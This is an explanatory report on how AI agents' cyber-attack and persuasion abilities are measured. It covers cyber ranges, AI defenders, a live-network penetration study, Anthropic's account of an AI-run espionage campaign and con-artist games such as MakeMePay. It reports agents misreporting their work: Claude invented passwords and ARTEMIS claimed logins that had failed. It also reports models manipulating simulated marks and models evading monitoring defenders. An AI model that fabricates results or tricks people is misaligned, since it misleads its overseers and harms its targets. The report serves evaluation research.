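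The improvement in May came from a newer checkpoint, which is a saved version of the same model. Completions of The Last Ones rose from 3 in 10 runs to 6 in 10. With so few runs, luck could explain much of that increase, but it is a less convincing explanation for the checkpoint's three completions of Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. AISI concluded that capability estimates can change noticeably between versions of a model as well as between models. A developer that tests an early version and releases a later one may therefore be relying on outdated results.

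Mythos Preview could take over a corporate network, but it had earlier failed on Cooling Tower, the industrial range. AISI explained that the model had got stuck in the office part of the range and never reached the industrial equipment. Its score of zero reflected the same kind of work as The Last Ones, so it did not show whether the model could manipulate industrial controllers.

AISI could have tested that ability separately by starting the model inside the industrial part, with the access a successful attacker would have had by then. Even without such a test, the three completed runs in May gave some evidence of industrial skill, because they passed through both parts. The seven incomplete runs are less informative, because any that failed in the office part would not have tested industrial skill.

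GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. On average, GLM-5.2 used slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach the seventh step of The Last Ones. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI pointed out that such a stall has at least two possible causes. The model may lack the technical skill for the next step, or it may be unable to carry out a long plan. Testers could check by starting a new run at the twelfth step with a short summary of what the agent has found. If the model then continued easily, its difficulty would probably be managing a long task.

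The prices of these attempts varied far more than the results. AISI calculates that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs. The extra runs would help only if DeepSeek sometimes succeeded, and it had the weakest average performance of the four models on The Last Ones.

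### Zero Energy, a range without a planted route

The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network that is certain to have a solution, because its designers put one there. On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models can find their own way through a company network with no intentionally planted route. SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture.

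Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three "forests", for corporate, management and research systems. A forest is a self-contained collection of Windows accounts and machines with its own administrators, so control of one does not automatically give control of the next. The company also encrypts or signs its internal traffic, keeps a dedicated workstation for its most powerful accounts and runs software that looks for attacks on individual machines. An agent starts on an attacker's computer with a network connection but no accounts on the Windows systems. It must gain administrative control of the research systems and prove it by recovering a secret that belongs to their chief administrator account.

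As in a CTF, the proof of success is a string, but the Windows network creates this one in its normal operation, and an attacker who has it can use it to control the research systems. Even so, AISI acknowledged that the objective was narrow. The agent did not have to find valuable research, copy it out of the network or disrupt the company's work.

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short one more. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test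 in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The five hours in the title refers to the fastest run.

The two Astra models also worked in ways that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different machines and built or repaired their own tools. AISI points out in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the models found attack paths that nobody had planted. This is stronger evidence of independent problem-solving than a completed run of The Last Ones, where a model can succeed by finding each planted weakness in turn.

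Leaving out the planted route makes failures harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no route that could be found. The Astra models' success showed that a route existed from the same starting position, so the lack of one does not explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failure. AISI also had no planned list of steps for measuring a failed run, although it had one for The Last Ones.

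Short tasks would have given little indication of such a large difference between the models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that each test a single skill. Astra's average success rate was 100% both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while Sol's was 94% in the first and 85% in the second. Small differences like these can add up over a long attack. If an attack had 30 independent steps, an agent that passed each one 94% of the time would complete the attack in about 16% of attempts (0.94³⁰ ≈ 0.16). Irregular's percentages are averages over separate challenges, so this calculation illustrates the effect and does not predict results on Zero Energy.

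Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and Zero Energy was less protected than its design suggests. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they worked badly on the range's virtual machines. The network's software updates dated from before September 2026, and no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion. But it also had none of the old, neglected systems that give attackers an easy way into many real companies.

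An error in the range's router settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. They were supposed to start outside the network and break into the company's exposed machines first. Instead, they could reach protected internal services directly, although they still had no accounts. The results therefore show what the Astra models can do once an attacker is inside the network, and provide no evidence about the first break-in. AISI plans to separate the parts of the network more strongly and to test future models from both outside and inside.

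## Defenders, alerts and the difference from real networks

When AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that its ranges were easier targets than real networks because they had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize agents for setting off alarms. These gaps remained when AISI described the ranges again in July. Zero Energy, the later range, ran software to detect attacks, but nobody acted on what it found.

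### How defences change an attacker's best strategy

On a cyber range without alarms, an agent has no reason to be careful. Suppose it needs 100 pieces of information about a network, and its fastest method has a 2% chance, for each piece, of alerting a defender who will then remove it. The chance of collecting all 100 unnoticed is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A slower method with a 0.1% chance of an alert each time would go unnoticed in about 90% of attempts. Without a defender, the slower method only uses more time and tokens, so an agent that chooses it scores worse, even though it would be more dangerous to a monitored company.

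Defensive tools change which skills an agent needs. On an unprotected machine, a well-known attack program works once the agent downloads it. Antivirus software may recognise the program and delete it, so the agent has to alter it, write a replacement or find another route. An agent that can do this gets the same score on a range without such software as one that can only run programs other people wrote.

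The lack of a defender matters most in long attacks. In an undefended network, a stolen password keeps working and the agent keeps every machine it has taken over, so it can retry failed steps until it runs out of tokens. A defender can change the password, disconnect the machine and repair the flaw that let the agent in, which may force the agent to start over.

A high score on an undefended range shows that an agent can find and use a network's weaknesses when nobody interferes. A low score is usually more reassuring, but defences can also help an attacker. Monitoring systems have passwords and flaws, and an attacker who takes one over can see much of the network.

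### Building a defended range

Logging is the easiest addition. Each machine records logins, commands and network connections and sends the records to a central server, where detection rules flag suspicious patterns, such as fifty failed logins in a minute. Alerts that nobody answers don't hinder the attack, but they let the tester report what a defender could have seen. For example, a result for The Last Ones could include the step at which the first alert appeared.

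Endpoint protection is software on individual machines that blocks or deletes suspicious programs. It is harder to reproduce because its behaviour depends on the product, its settings and its last update. Designers can also add decoys. An ordinary idle machine wastes an attacker's time, while a honeypot, which is a machine or service with no legitimate use, can also reveal the attacker because nobody else has a reason to touch it.

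Someone or something then has to respond to the alerts. Human defenders are the most realistic choice, but they are expensive and learn from each run, so later attacks face a better-prepared team. A script that disconnects any machine after its third alert behaves the same way every time, but an agent may discover the rule and stay just below the limit. An AI defender can investigate an alert and choose a response, and testers can run it as often as they like, but the attacker's score then also depends on the defending model. If testers upgrade the defender, an attacking model may score lower than its predecessor without being any weaker, so testers should use the same version of the defender to compare attackers fairly.

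A realistic range also needs background activity by simulated staff. Suppose a company's employees cause 100,000 recorded events a day, and a detection rule wrongly flags 0.1% of them. The defender gets 100 false alerts a day, so if an intruder sets off five more, fewer than 1 in 20 alerts are real. On a range without staff, all five alerts point to the intruder, which makes the defender look better than it would in a company. Without staff, an attack can also be harder than it would be in a company. In one session of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacking agent sent 21 phishing emails into a network where nobody could open them.

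Testers also need to measure more than success. Roughly speaking, an attack succeeds if the agent reaches its objective before the defender has both noticed and removed it:

T(objective) < T(detection) + T(response)

Suppose agent A steals a design in 40 minutes and sets off its first alert after 10 minutes. Agent B takes three hours and sets off its first alert an hour after the theft. A defender who needs 20 minutes to respond stops A but not B. In a test without a defender, both succeed and A looks better because it is faster. A tester who records these times can use the same runs to estimate the outcome for different response speeds, although an agent might behave differently if it noticed a response.

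The number of alerts shows how many chances the defender had, and the agent's progress before its removal shows how much damage a failed attack did. Testers should also record what the defence breaks, since a defender can stop almost any attack by disconnecting the whole network.

### Decoys and antivirus software in AgentCyberRange

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides an open set of targets that includes several of these defences. One part tests the first break-in, which AISI's early ranges omit. It contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, such as blogs and online shops. Of these, 18 were undisclosed, 56 were already public, and the team planted the other 36.

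The other part has 8 ranges with 156 internal machines. Only 43 of the machines lie on an attack route, so the agent has to recognise that the other 113 are useless to it. Some machines restart periodically, and an agent that hasn't prepared a way back in loses its access. Some ranges have antivirus software or honeypots, and some include a simulated defender that reacts to noisy scans and repeated failed logins. A toolchain called CAGE sets up the targets and checks the results.

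Each task has three hint levels. At the lowest, the agent receives only an address. For web applications, the middle level identifies the vulnerable pages and the highest adds the type of each flaw. For the networks, the middle level gives a map and the highest gives specific weaknesses or other details, such as where to find leaked passwords.

The team tested six systems, each a model with a scaffold, and gave each one three attempts per task. The results without hints were as follows.

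| Model | Web: average | Web: solved at least once in three attempts | Networks: average | Networks: solved at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
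| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

The network percentages measure progress machine by machine, so GPT-5.5's 31.7% does not mean that it fully took over nearly a third of the networks. Opus 4.7's network results exclude 12 attempts that ended when the model refused to continue.

With the most concrete hints, GPT-5.5's averages rose to 33.0% on web applications and 46.3% on networks. For most systems, the web results improved most when the hints named the vulnerable pages, which suggests that the agents had more trouble finding the flaws than exploiting them. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page, but only 11% of those six interactions away. A network map helped several systems very little because they still had to work out which machine to attack and how to reach it.

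When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, agents could alter the file and quickly regain access, so recognising known files was often not enough to stop them. But the agents repeatedly triggered honeypots and generated warnings in the logs. They also wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, whereas an experienced tester would have looked for more promising targets first.

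An agent gets credit for a machine once it leaves a marker file there, even if it has set off an alarm. Some of GPT-5.5's 31.7% may therefore come from machines it took over after an alert defender would have removed it. On a real network, alarms from the first attempt would also warn the defender before the second, which affects how to read the results for three attempts.

These results don't show how much the defences reduced the agents' success, because Liu and colleagues report averages across ranges that differ in their defences, layout and weaknesses. GPT-5.5's results here aren't directly comparable with its three completions of The Last Ones in ten attempts, because each AgentCyberRange task had a two-hour limit and the network tasks allowed at most 500 steps. The benchmark also leaves out phishing and attacks on Windows domains, which are a large part of many real intrusions.

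One failure supports building ranges with connected clues. In one range, agents were meant to find a password in a company wiki that opened the code repository, which would then lead them to a flaw in another program. The agents took over the wiki but didn't search it systematically for passwords. PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), failed in the same way.

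### AI attackers against AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, isolates the effect of a defender better because the researchers ran the same networks with and without one. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that can run on a company's own computers. Some of the researchers worked for Alias Robotics and some for CYBER RANGES, which supplied two of the networks, so the team was partly testing its own products.

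The first comparison used two networks from an open-source platform, with a limit of 60 minutes per session. Without a defender, the attacker captured all 6 flags on a 6-machine network and 20 of 30 on a 30-machine network. With a single defender on one important machine, the attacker still captured 4 of 6 flags on the small network and 18 to 21 of 30 on the large one. With a defender on every machine, or one defender with administrator access to all of them, the attacker captured nothing. On the larger network, using one defender with administrator access cost as little as $1.31 per session, compared with $63 for 30 separate Opus defenders.

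On the larger network, however, the successful defenders blocked incoming traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. This did no harm in the range because it had no customers or employees who needed those servers. A company that did the same would stop the intruder but also disrupt its own business. The result shows that an AI defender can act quickly, but not that it can protect a network while keeping it usable.

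The second comparison used two more complex and realistic networks from CYBER RANGES. One imitated a technology company, and the other imitated a healthcare provider connected to a government agency.

| Network | Defender | Machines taken over | Attack time | First detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min | n/a |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min | About 2 hours |
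| Technology company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min | About 20 minutes |
| Healthcare and government | None | 16, including some beyond the planned 15 | About 48 h over several sessions | n/a |
| Healthcare and government | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min | 32 minutes |
| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min | Never |

At the technology company, the Opus defender changed the staff's passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system and found a new administrator password in the records of the defender's own commands. The attacker still gained control of the company's accounts, although the attack took three times as long. The small defender noticed the intruder much sooner, but this was of no use because it did not respond effectively. It changed no passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out of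 its own machine.

On the other network, the Opus defender contained the attacker 16 minutes after detecting it. The small defender has the same zero in the table, but it was the network's existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts that kept the attacker out. The small defender put firewall rules on its own machine, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attack.

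The comparison also overstates what both defenders achieved, because the attacker had much less time against them. The attacker needed about 48 hours to take over the undefended network and gained control of only 3 of 15 machines in its first session, which lasted 4 hours and 10 minutes. That session is a fairer baseline for the 4 hours and 39 minutes it had against the small defender.

Other conditions favoured the defenders. They started 30 minutes before the attacker, with administrator passwords and full documentation. Real security staff know their own network too, but they don't know when an attack will start. The researchers had told the attacker to be stealthy, but it made so much noise scanning the network and guessing passwords that the researchers think their results probably overstate how well the defenders detect attacks. Each defender had only one run on each of the two CYBER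 RANGES networks, so the results can't show how much a defender usually helps.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

Even a defended range contains only the machines, staff and defenders that its designers thought of. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a real network instead. Ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. The professionals each received $2,000 and worked for up to ten hours, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of longer agent runs.

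Each valid finding earned points for technical complexity and for severity. Severity points ranged from 1 for a finding of minor interest to 8 for a critical vulnerability. The best professional scored 111.4. ARTEMIS, a scaffold the team built to divide the work among many agents, came second with 95.2 points when it used a mixture of models. It made 11 submissions, of which 9 were valid. A version that used only GPT-5 scored 53.2, ahead of five of the ten professionals.

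The study also allows a small comparison between test scores and results on a real network. Three of the systems have both a success rate on Cybench, a collection of CTF challenges, and a score on the university network.

| System | Cybench | University network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 points |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 points |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 points |

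The first two systems use the same model and did almost equally well on CTFs, but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as many points on the real network. Lin and colleagues explain that their scaffold helps a model plan and keep going in a large environment but adds no security knowledge. Single-machine challenges hardly test those abilities. The two CyAgent versions ranked in the opposite order on the real network, but each had only one live run, so the small difference between them could be due to chance. These results are evidence against using CTF scores to predict success on real networks. They don't show whether a cyber range would have predicted it better.

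The real network also had features that designers might leave out of a range. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS missed it because the agent worked through typed commands, a weakness that would not show up in a range with only command-line machines. ARTEMIS did break into an old server that the professionals gave up on, whose web page modern browsers refused to load. A range with only modern web pages would not reveal this advantage.

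The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that humans had found and it had missed. With hints, it found each flaw in at least one trial, so its main difficulty was recognising where to look. Newer models seemed to have the same weakness on the web tasks in AgentCyberRange, which is some evidence that these artificial tasks reproduce a difficulty agents have on a real network.

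The study offers little evidence about defence, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The network was real, but it lacked the usual response to an intruder, as did AISI's early ranges. The results can support claims about finding weaknesses in a large, untidy network, but not about staying hidden or surviving a defender's response.

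These results also come from one university that agreed to take part and whose machines mostly ran Unix-like systems. Companies that refuse such tests may be better or worse protected. The professionals volunteered after referrals and public calls, and had far less time than the one or two weeks that most penetration tests take. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents could do a year later.

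### An espionage campaign as field evidence

Real attacks are the only direct evidence of what happens when the target has not agreed to a test. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude scanned networks, found and exploited vulnerabilities, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it extracted.

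Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as moving from scanning to a break-in. In one example sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

If the account is accurate, an agent could do most of the work of a real intrusion in 2025 with human supervision. According to the account, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. This supports the university study's observation that ARTEMIS reported successful logins that had failed. On a range, a program checks the result, and a false claim barely affects the agent's score. A real attacker has to check it by hand, so range scores leave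 out part of the work that an unreliable agent creates.

The campaign cannot show whether success rates on ranges match those on real networks. A handful of successes among 30 targets might mean three or six, a rate of 10% or 20%, and either rate would describe humans and AI working together. Outsiders do not know how many attempts the group made on each target, how well the targets were protected or how many noticed the intrusion.

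Anthropic also sees only how people use Claude, and can report only the campaigns it detects. Its reports leave out quieter attackers and those who use other models, which may make agents look clumsier than they are. Minor failed attempts may also go unnoticed, which would make agents look more successful than they are. Accidental intrusions by agents being tested are also unrepresentative, since nobody chose their targets as a sample of companies in general.

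Secrecy makes the account difficult to check. CyberScoop reports that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the account for containing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own records. He also said that the techniques it describes were already achievable with existing tools. Anthropic agrees that the group relied mainly on standard tools, but considers the degree of automation new. Outsiders are least able to verify that claim, because the evidence is in Anthropic's own records. SC Media called for details of success rates, an explanation of how Anthropic identified the group, and confirmation from the affected organisations or government agencies.

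Ranges also usually leave out the model's provider, which can notice misuse and cut off access even if the victim sees nothing. The campaign ended with Anthropic banning the attackers' accounts as it identified them over ten days. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't face this risk.

### What a proper comparison would need

To find out whether cyber ranges predict real results, researchers would have to compare how the same models rank on ranges and on real networks whose owners had given permission. Each model would need the same scaffold, budget and starting access in both settings. The researchers should choose real networks from several kinds of organisation before seeing any results. A few managers would have to know about the test so they could stop it, but the security staff should respond as they would to any intruder. The researchers would have to publish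 every run, including the failures.

One way to measure the agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The three systems from the university study rank 1, 2, 3 on Cybench and 1, 3, 2 on the live network, so Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. This means very little with so few systems, because two unrelated rankings of three systems agree perfectly one time in six, compared with one time in 720 for six systems.

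Even if a range ranked models in the same order as real networks, its results would not be enough to estimate harm. For example, three models might succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of attempts on a range but only 8%, 6% and 4% on real networks. The rankings would match, but the range would overstate success tenfold. A government could use such a range to identify the most capable attacker, but not to estimate how many companies that model could break into.

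Real networks also change during the test. Owners want to repair a flaw as soon as an agent finds it, and the next agent then attacks a safer network. Running the models in random order would keep these repairs from systematically favouring any one model. Evaluators could also test every model on a faithful copy of the network and only a few on the original. Lin and colleagues plan to build replicas that other teams can run, which would make such comparisons easier.

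No published comparison appears to meet these conditions. The university study comes closest, but it compares a live network with CTFs and lacks a normal defensive response. AISI has used several models to look for weaknesses in a staging version (a copy for trying out changes) of its own research platform. Over two weeks, the teams found several real faults, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. This shows that models can find unplanted faults in a real organisation's systems, but AISI's own staff directed the models, and the aim was to find faults to repair. In April 2026, AISI said it would track how AI-run penetration tests perform on real systems. If it tests the same models on its ranges under similar conditions, it could make the missing comparison.

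## Simulated people as targets of persuasion

Many automated persuasion tests use a simulated person as the target. This is a program, usually a prompted language model, that stands in for a human in a conversation. The model under test, called the persuader, argues with the simulated person, and the tester measures whether the simulated person's decision or stated opinion changes.

Simulated people are much cheaper than human participants. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, analysed 255 conversations with people recruited online, each of whom took part once. The same team ran 7,290 conversations to compare six persuaders on three kinds of simulated person, with 405 conversations for each pairing.

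Testers can also reset a simulated person, which they can't do with a human participant. Every persuader can then face a simulated person who starts with the same belief and has no memory of the last conversation.

Simulated people also let testers study manipulation without exposing anyone to it. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine automated tests on 15 models. In one, the model plays a con artist, and in another it argues for claims it has been told are false.

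### Building a simulated person

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can convince a shopkeeper that closing the high street to cars would help its shops. To simulate the shopkeeper, the designer starts by giving a program a persona, which is a description in its prompt of someone who is 52, sells hardware, delivers by van and distrusts consultants. The persona affects which objections the program raises and how it words them.

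The designer then sets the starting beliefs. The shopkeeper's agreement with the proposition might be 30 out of 100. The designer can add beliefs that support this opinion, such as the belief that most customers arrive by car. A persuader can then change the opinion by changing a supporting belief, for example by showing that most customers walk.

The program also needs a memory. In the simplest designs this is the transcript, which the software adds to the prompt at every turn. The model must then infer the shopkeeper's current opinion again each time, and the opinion may change for no good reason. Other designs store the opinion separately as a number.

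A stored belief needs a rule for changing it. The standard one is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a proposition by how much more likely the new evidence is if the proposition is true than if it is false. People often depart from this rule, and economists and psychologists have described several of the ways. Grether's model adds two exponents:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

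With α = β = 1, this is Bayes' rule. If α is below 1, the person gives too little weight to what they already believed, and if β is above 1, they give too much weight to the new evidence. Suppose the persuader reports that sales rose in a neighbouring town after a similar closure, and that such a report is twice as likely if closures help shops as if they don't. The shopkeeper starts at 30, which is odds of 3 to 7.

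| Rule | Belief after the message |
|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 46 |
| Conservative: halfway between the old belief and the Bayesian one | 38 |
| Neglect of the old belief (α = 0.5, β = 1) | 57 |
| Overreaction to evidence (α = 1, β = 2) | 63 |

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote rules of this kind into prompts, along with a rule for motivated updating, in which a person trades accuracy against the comfort of keeping an old belief. Their models played the court in criminal trials from London's Old Bailey and received the evidence in three rounds. Large models could follow the rules approximately. Small models struggled, but training them to follow the rules reduced their errors by 26.5% on settings outside those used in training. A designer can therefore choose how a simulated person changes its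 mind, but still has to find out which rule fits real shopkeepers.

The program then has to reply in words, because the persuader uses the reply to choose its next argument. "My customers all drive" is much more informative than "I'm not convinced." The reply also has to match the stored belief, or the persuader will respond to the wrong opinion.

Finally, the tester chooses an outcome to measure, which can be a rating from 0 to 100 or an act, such as making a payment, casting a vote or disclosing a password. In the Old Bailey trials, the court both reported a belief about guilt and chose whether to convict.

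### Measuring belief change

Persuasion, in these tests, is belief change in the persuader's direction. Moore and colleagues calculate it as

persuasion = s × (belief after − belief before)

where s is 1 if the persuader argues for the proposition and −1 if it argues against. In their experiments, the persuader argues for the proposition if the person starts at 50 or below, and against it otherwise.

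Suppose the shopkeeper moves from 30 to 45, which counts as +15. A cyclist who starts at 80 hears arguments against the closure and drops to 70, which counts as +10. A café owner who starts at 60 also hears arguments against it but rises to 65, which counts as −5. The average is about 6.7 points. Averaging the raw changes would give only 3.3, because the cyclist's drop would cancel part of the shopkeeper's rise.

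Because the persuader always takes the opposite side, some of this movement may not be caused by its arguments. People who give an extreme rating at first often give a milder one the second time, which the formula counts as persuasion. Moore and colleagues therefore had a control group rate one proposition while discussing an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Conversations about the proposition itself moved people significantly more.

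Other tests assign the persuader a fixed side, so people who already agree have little room to move. One of the nine methods that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran divides the change in agreement by the largest change possible toward the assigned side. This makes people with different starting points comparable, but a move from 90 to 95 on a 100-point scale would count as 0.5, the same as a move from 30 to 65.

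### Plain prompts and detailed personas

The simplest simulated person is a language model told to hold an opinion and respond to arguments. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) uses another language model to rate the persuader's effectiveness on a five-point scale. When Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted this test, they found that the simulated person accepted almost every request unless they prompted it to resist. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also publishes the prompt.

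The persona can also affect which model appears most persuasive. In another of the nine tests, models try to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat, with one persona that is easy to persuade and another that is hard. The 15 models' rankings with the two personas had a correlation of −0.30. With so few models, this is consistent with no relationship between the rankings, but not with strong agreement.

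*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses much more detailed personas. It has 500 debates, 90 psychological consultations and 100 everyday requests, such as asking for a lift to the airport. The debates come from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. For each poster, a language model wrote a profile based on the topics they read about and the way they write. The simulated person follows this profile, but the persuader can't see it and has to work out what kind of person it is dealing with.

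After three exchanges, a judge model rates the quality of the conversation, how well the persuader tailored its arguments, and the effect on the client, each on a 9-point scale. GPT-5.1 had the highest average effect score of the ten models, 5.79. Most models scored above 7 for quality, so they could usually hold a good conversation without having much effect on the client.

When Han and colleagues showed persuaders the simulated client's profile, effect scores rose by 18.24% on average. Inaccurate profiles made little difference, so the gain came from correct information. But the simulated client also follows that profile when it answers, and real people don't consult a written description of themselves. The 18.24% may therefore overstate how much knowing a real person's habits and values would help a persuader.

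Han and colleagues also checked the judge and the client against real conversations. Reddit posters mark replies that changed their view, and the judge gave successful debates higher scores than unsuccessful ones about 96% of the time. However, a poster's last message may simply announce the change, which would make the judge's task easier. When the simulated client wrote that last message instead, the figure fell to 66.9%. Without a persona it was 60.5%, and guessing would give 50%. The persona helped, but the client was still a poor guide to whether a particular poster had changed their mind.

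In a small study, five people held 50 conversations with a persuader, and simulated versions of them debated the same topics. The average effect scores were similar, at 4.94 for the people and 4.77 for the simulations. But the correlation between paired conversations was only about 0.45, so the simulations matched the average much better than they matched individual conversations. DeepSeek-v3.2 both played the simulated people and judged the results, which could have made the simulated conversations look more convincing.

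### MakeMePay and MakeMeSay

OpenAI's early persuasion tests measured what the target did instead of what opinion it held. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist who tries to talk a "mark", played by another model, into handing over some of the $100 the mark has just received. In MakeMeSay, the tested model receives a secret codeword, such as "crate", and has to get another model to say it in an ordinary-looking conversation. The tested model fails if it says the word first, or if the other model can name the word when told about the game afterwards.

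OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, published in February 2025, reports that GPT-4.5 received a payment in 57% of MakeMePay conversations with GPT-4o as the simulated target, more than any other model tested. But OpenAI's deep research system, run without web access, took the largest share of the available money, 21%. GPT-4.5 often asked for only $2 or $3. At $3 per payment, 100 conversations would have yielded $171 of a possible $10,000, or less than 2%. Which model is more dangerous depends on whether the concern is the number of victims or the amount stolen.

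The two games also ranked the models differently. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its MakeMeSay games, while deep research won only 24%, less than GPT-4o.

The mark in MakeMePay is a program that loses nothing by paying, so any caution it shows comes from its prompt. In the UK AI Security Institute's version, *Make Me Pay*, testers can choose a balanced mark that is careful with money, a guarded one that expects deception and is told not to pay, or a generous one that tries to give the money away as soon as possible. The same persuader could look harmless or very dangerous depending on which mark the testers choose.

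In the GPT-4.5 document, OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach to these tests because real influence operations often involve repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a short game leaves out. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the risks the company tracks under that framework. OpenAI now relies on usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, calls the company's approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and favours monitoring after release over testing before release. Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework.

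The UK AI Security Institute maintains versions of *MakeMeSay* and *MakeMePay* that other testers can use, and it last updated both in February 2026. In the comparison that Dementaviciute and colleagues published in October 2026, some newer models refused to play. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused every MakeMeSay game, and both it and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every MakeMePay conversation. The researchers scored each refusal as zero, so these models' low rankings don't show how well they could manipulate people.

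Models can also refuse indirectly. In the test with false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs instead of arguing for it. When it did argue as instructed, it convinced the simulated person 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. Its score was low because of its safeguards, and anyone who bypassed them would have had a very persuasive model.

Across the eight tests that gave consistent results, the average correlation between two rankings was only 0.25. Leaving out refusals raised it to 0.34. Among the five models accessed through their providers, which included the most capable ones, the average was zero. A developer could therefore make a strong model look more or less persuasive than its rivals by choosing a different test.

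Only one of the nine tests has more than one target. In that test, the persuader defends a wrong answer in a debate with two other agents. This is very different from a simulated community, where opinions would spread between people who know each other. The debate test was also the only one whose results were too inconsistent to include, partly because of a cap on message length. Without the cap, the results were more consistent, but the ranking of the models was very different.

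### PersuasionTrace and its belief network

PersuasionTrace, a framework by Moore and colleagues, compares simulated people with records of how real people's beliefs change during a conversation. Participants in the United States talked to GPT-5, usually for four turns, and rated their agreement with a proposition after each of its messages. Ratings taken only before and after the conversation would miss much of this change. A person whose agreement goes from 20 to 60 and then down to 50 has the same first and last ratings as one whose agreement rises steadily from 20 to 50, but a simulator that reproduces only the steady rise would be wrong about the first person.

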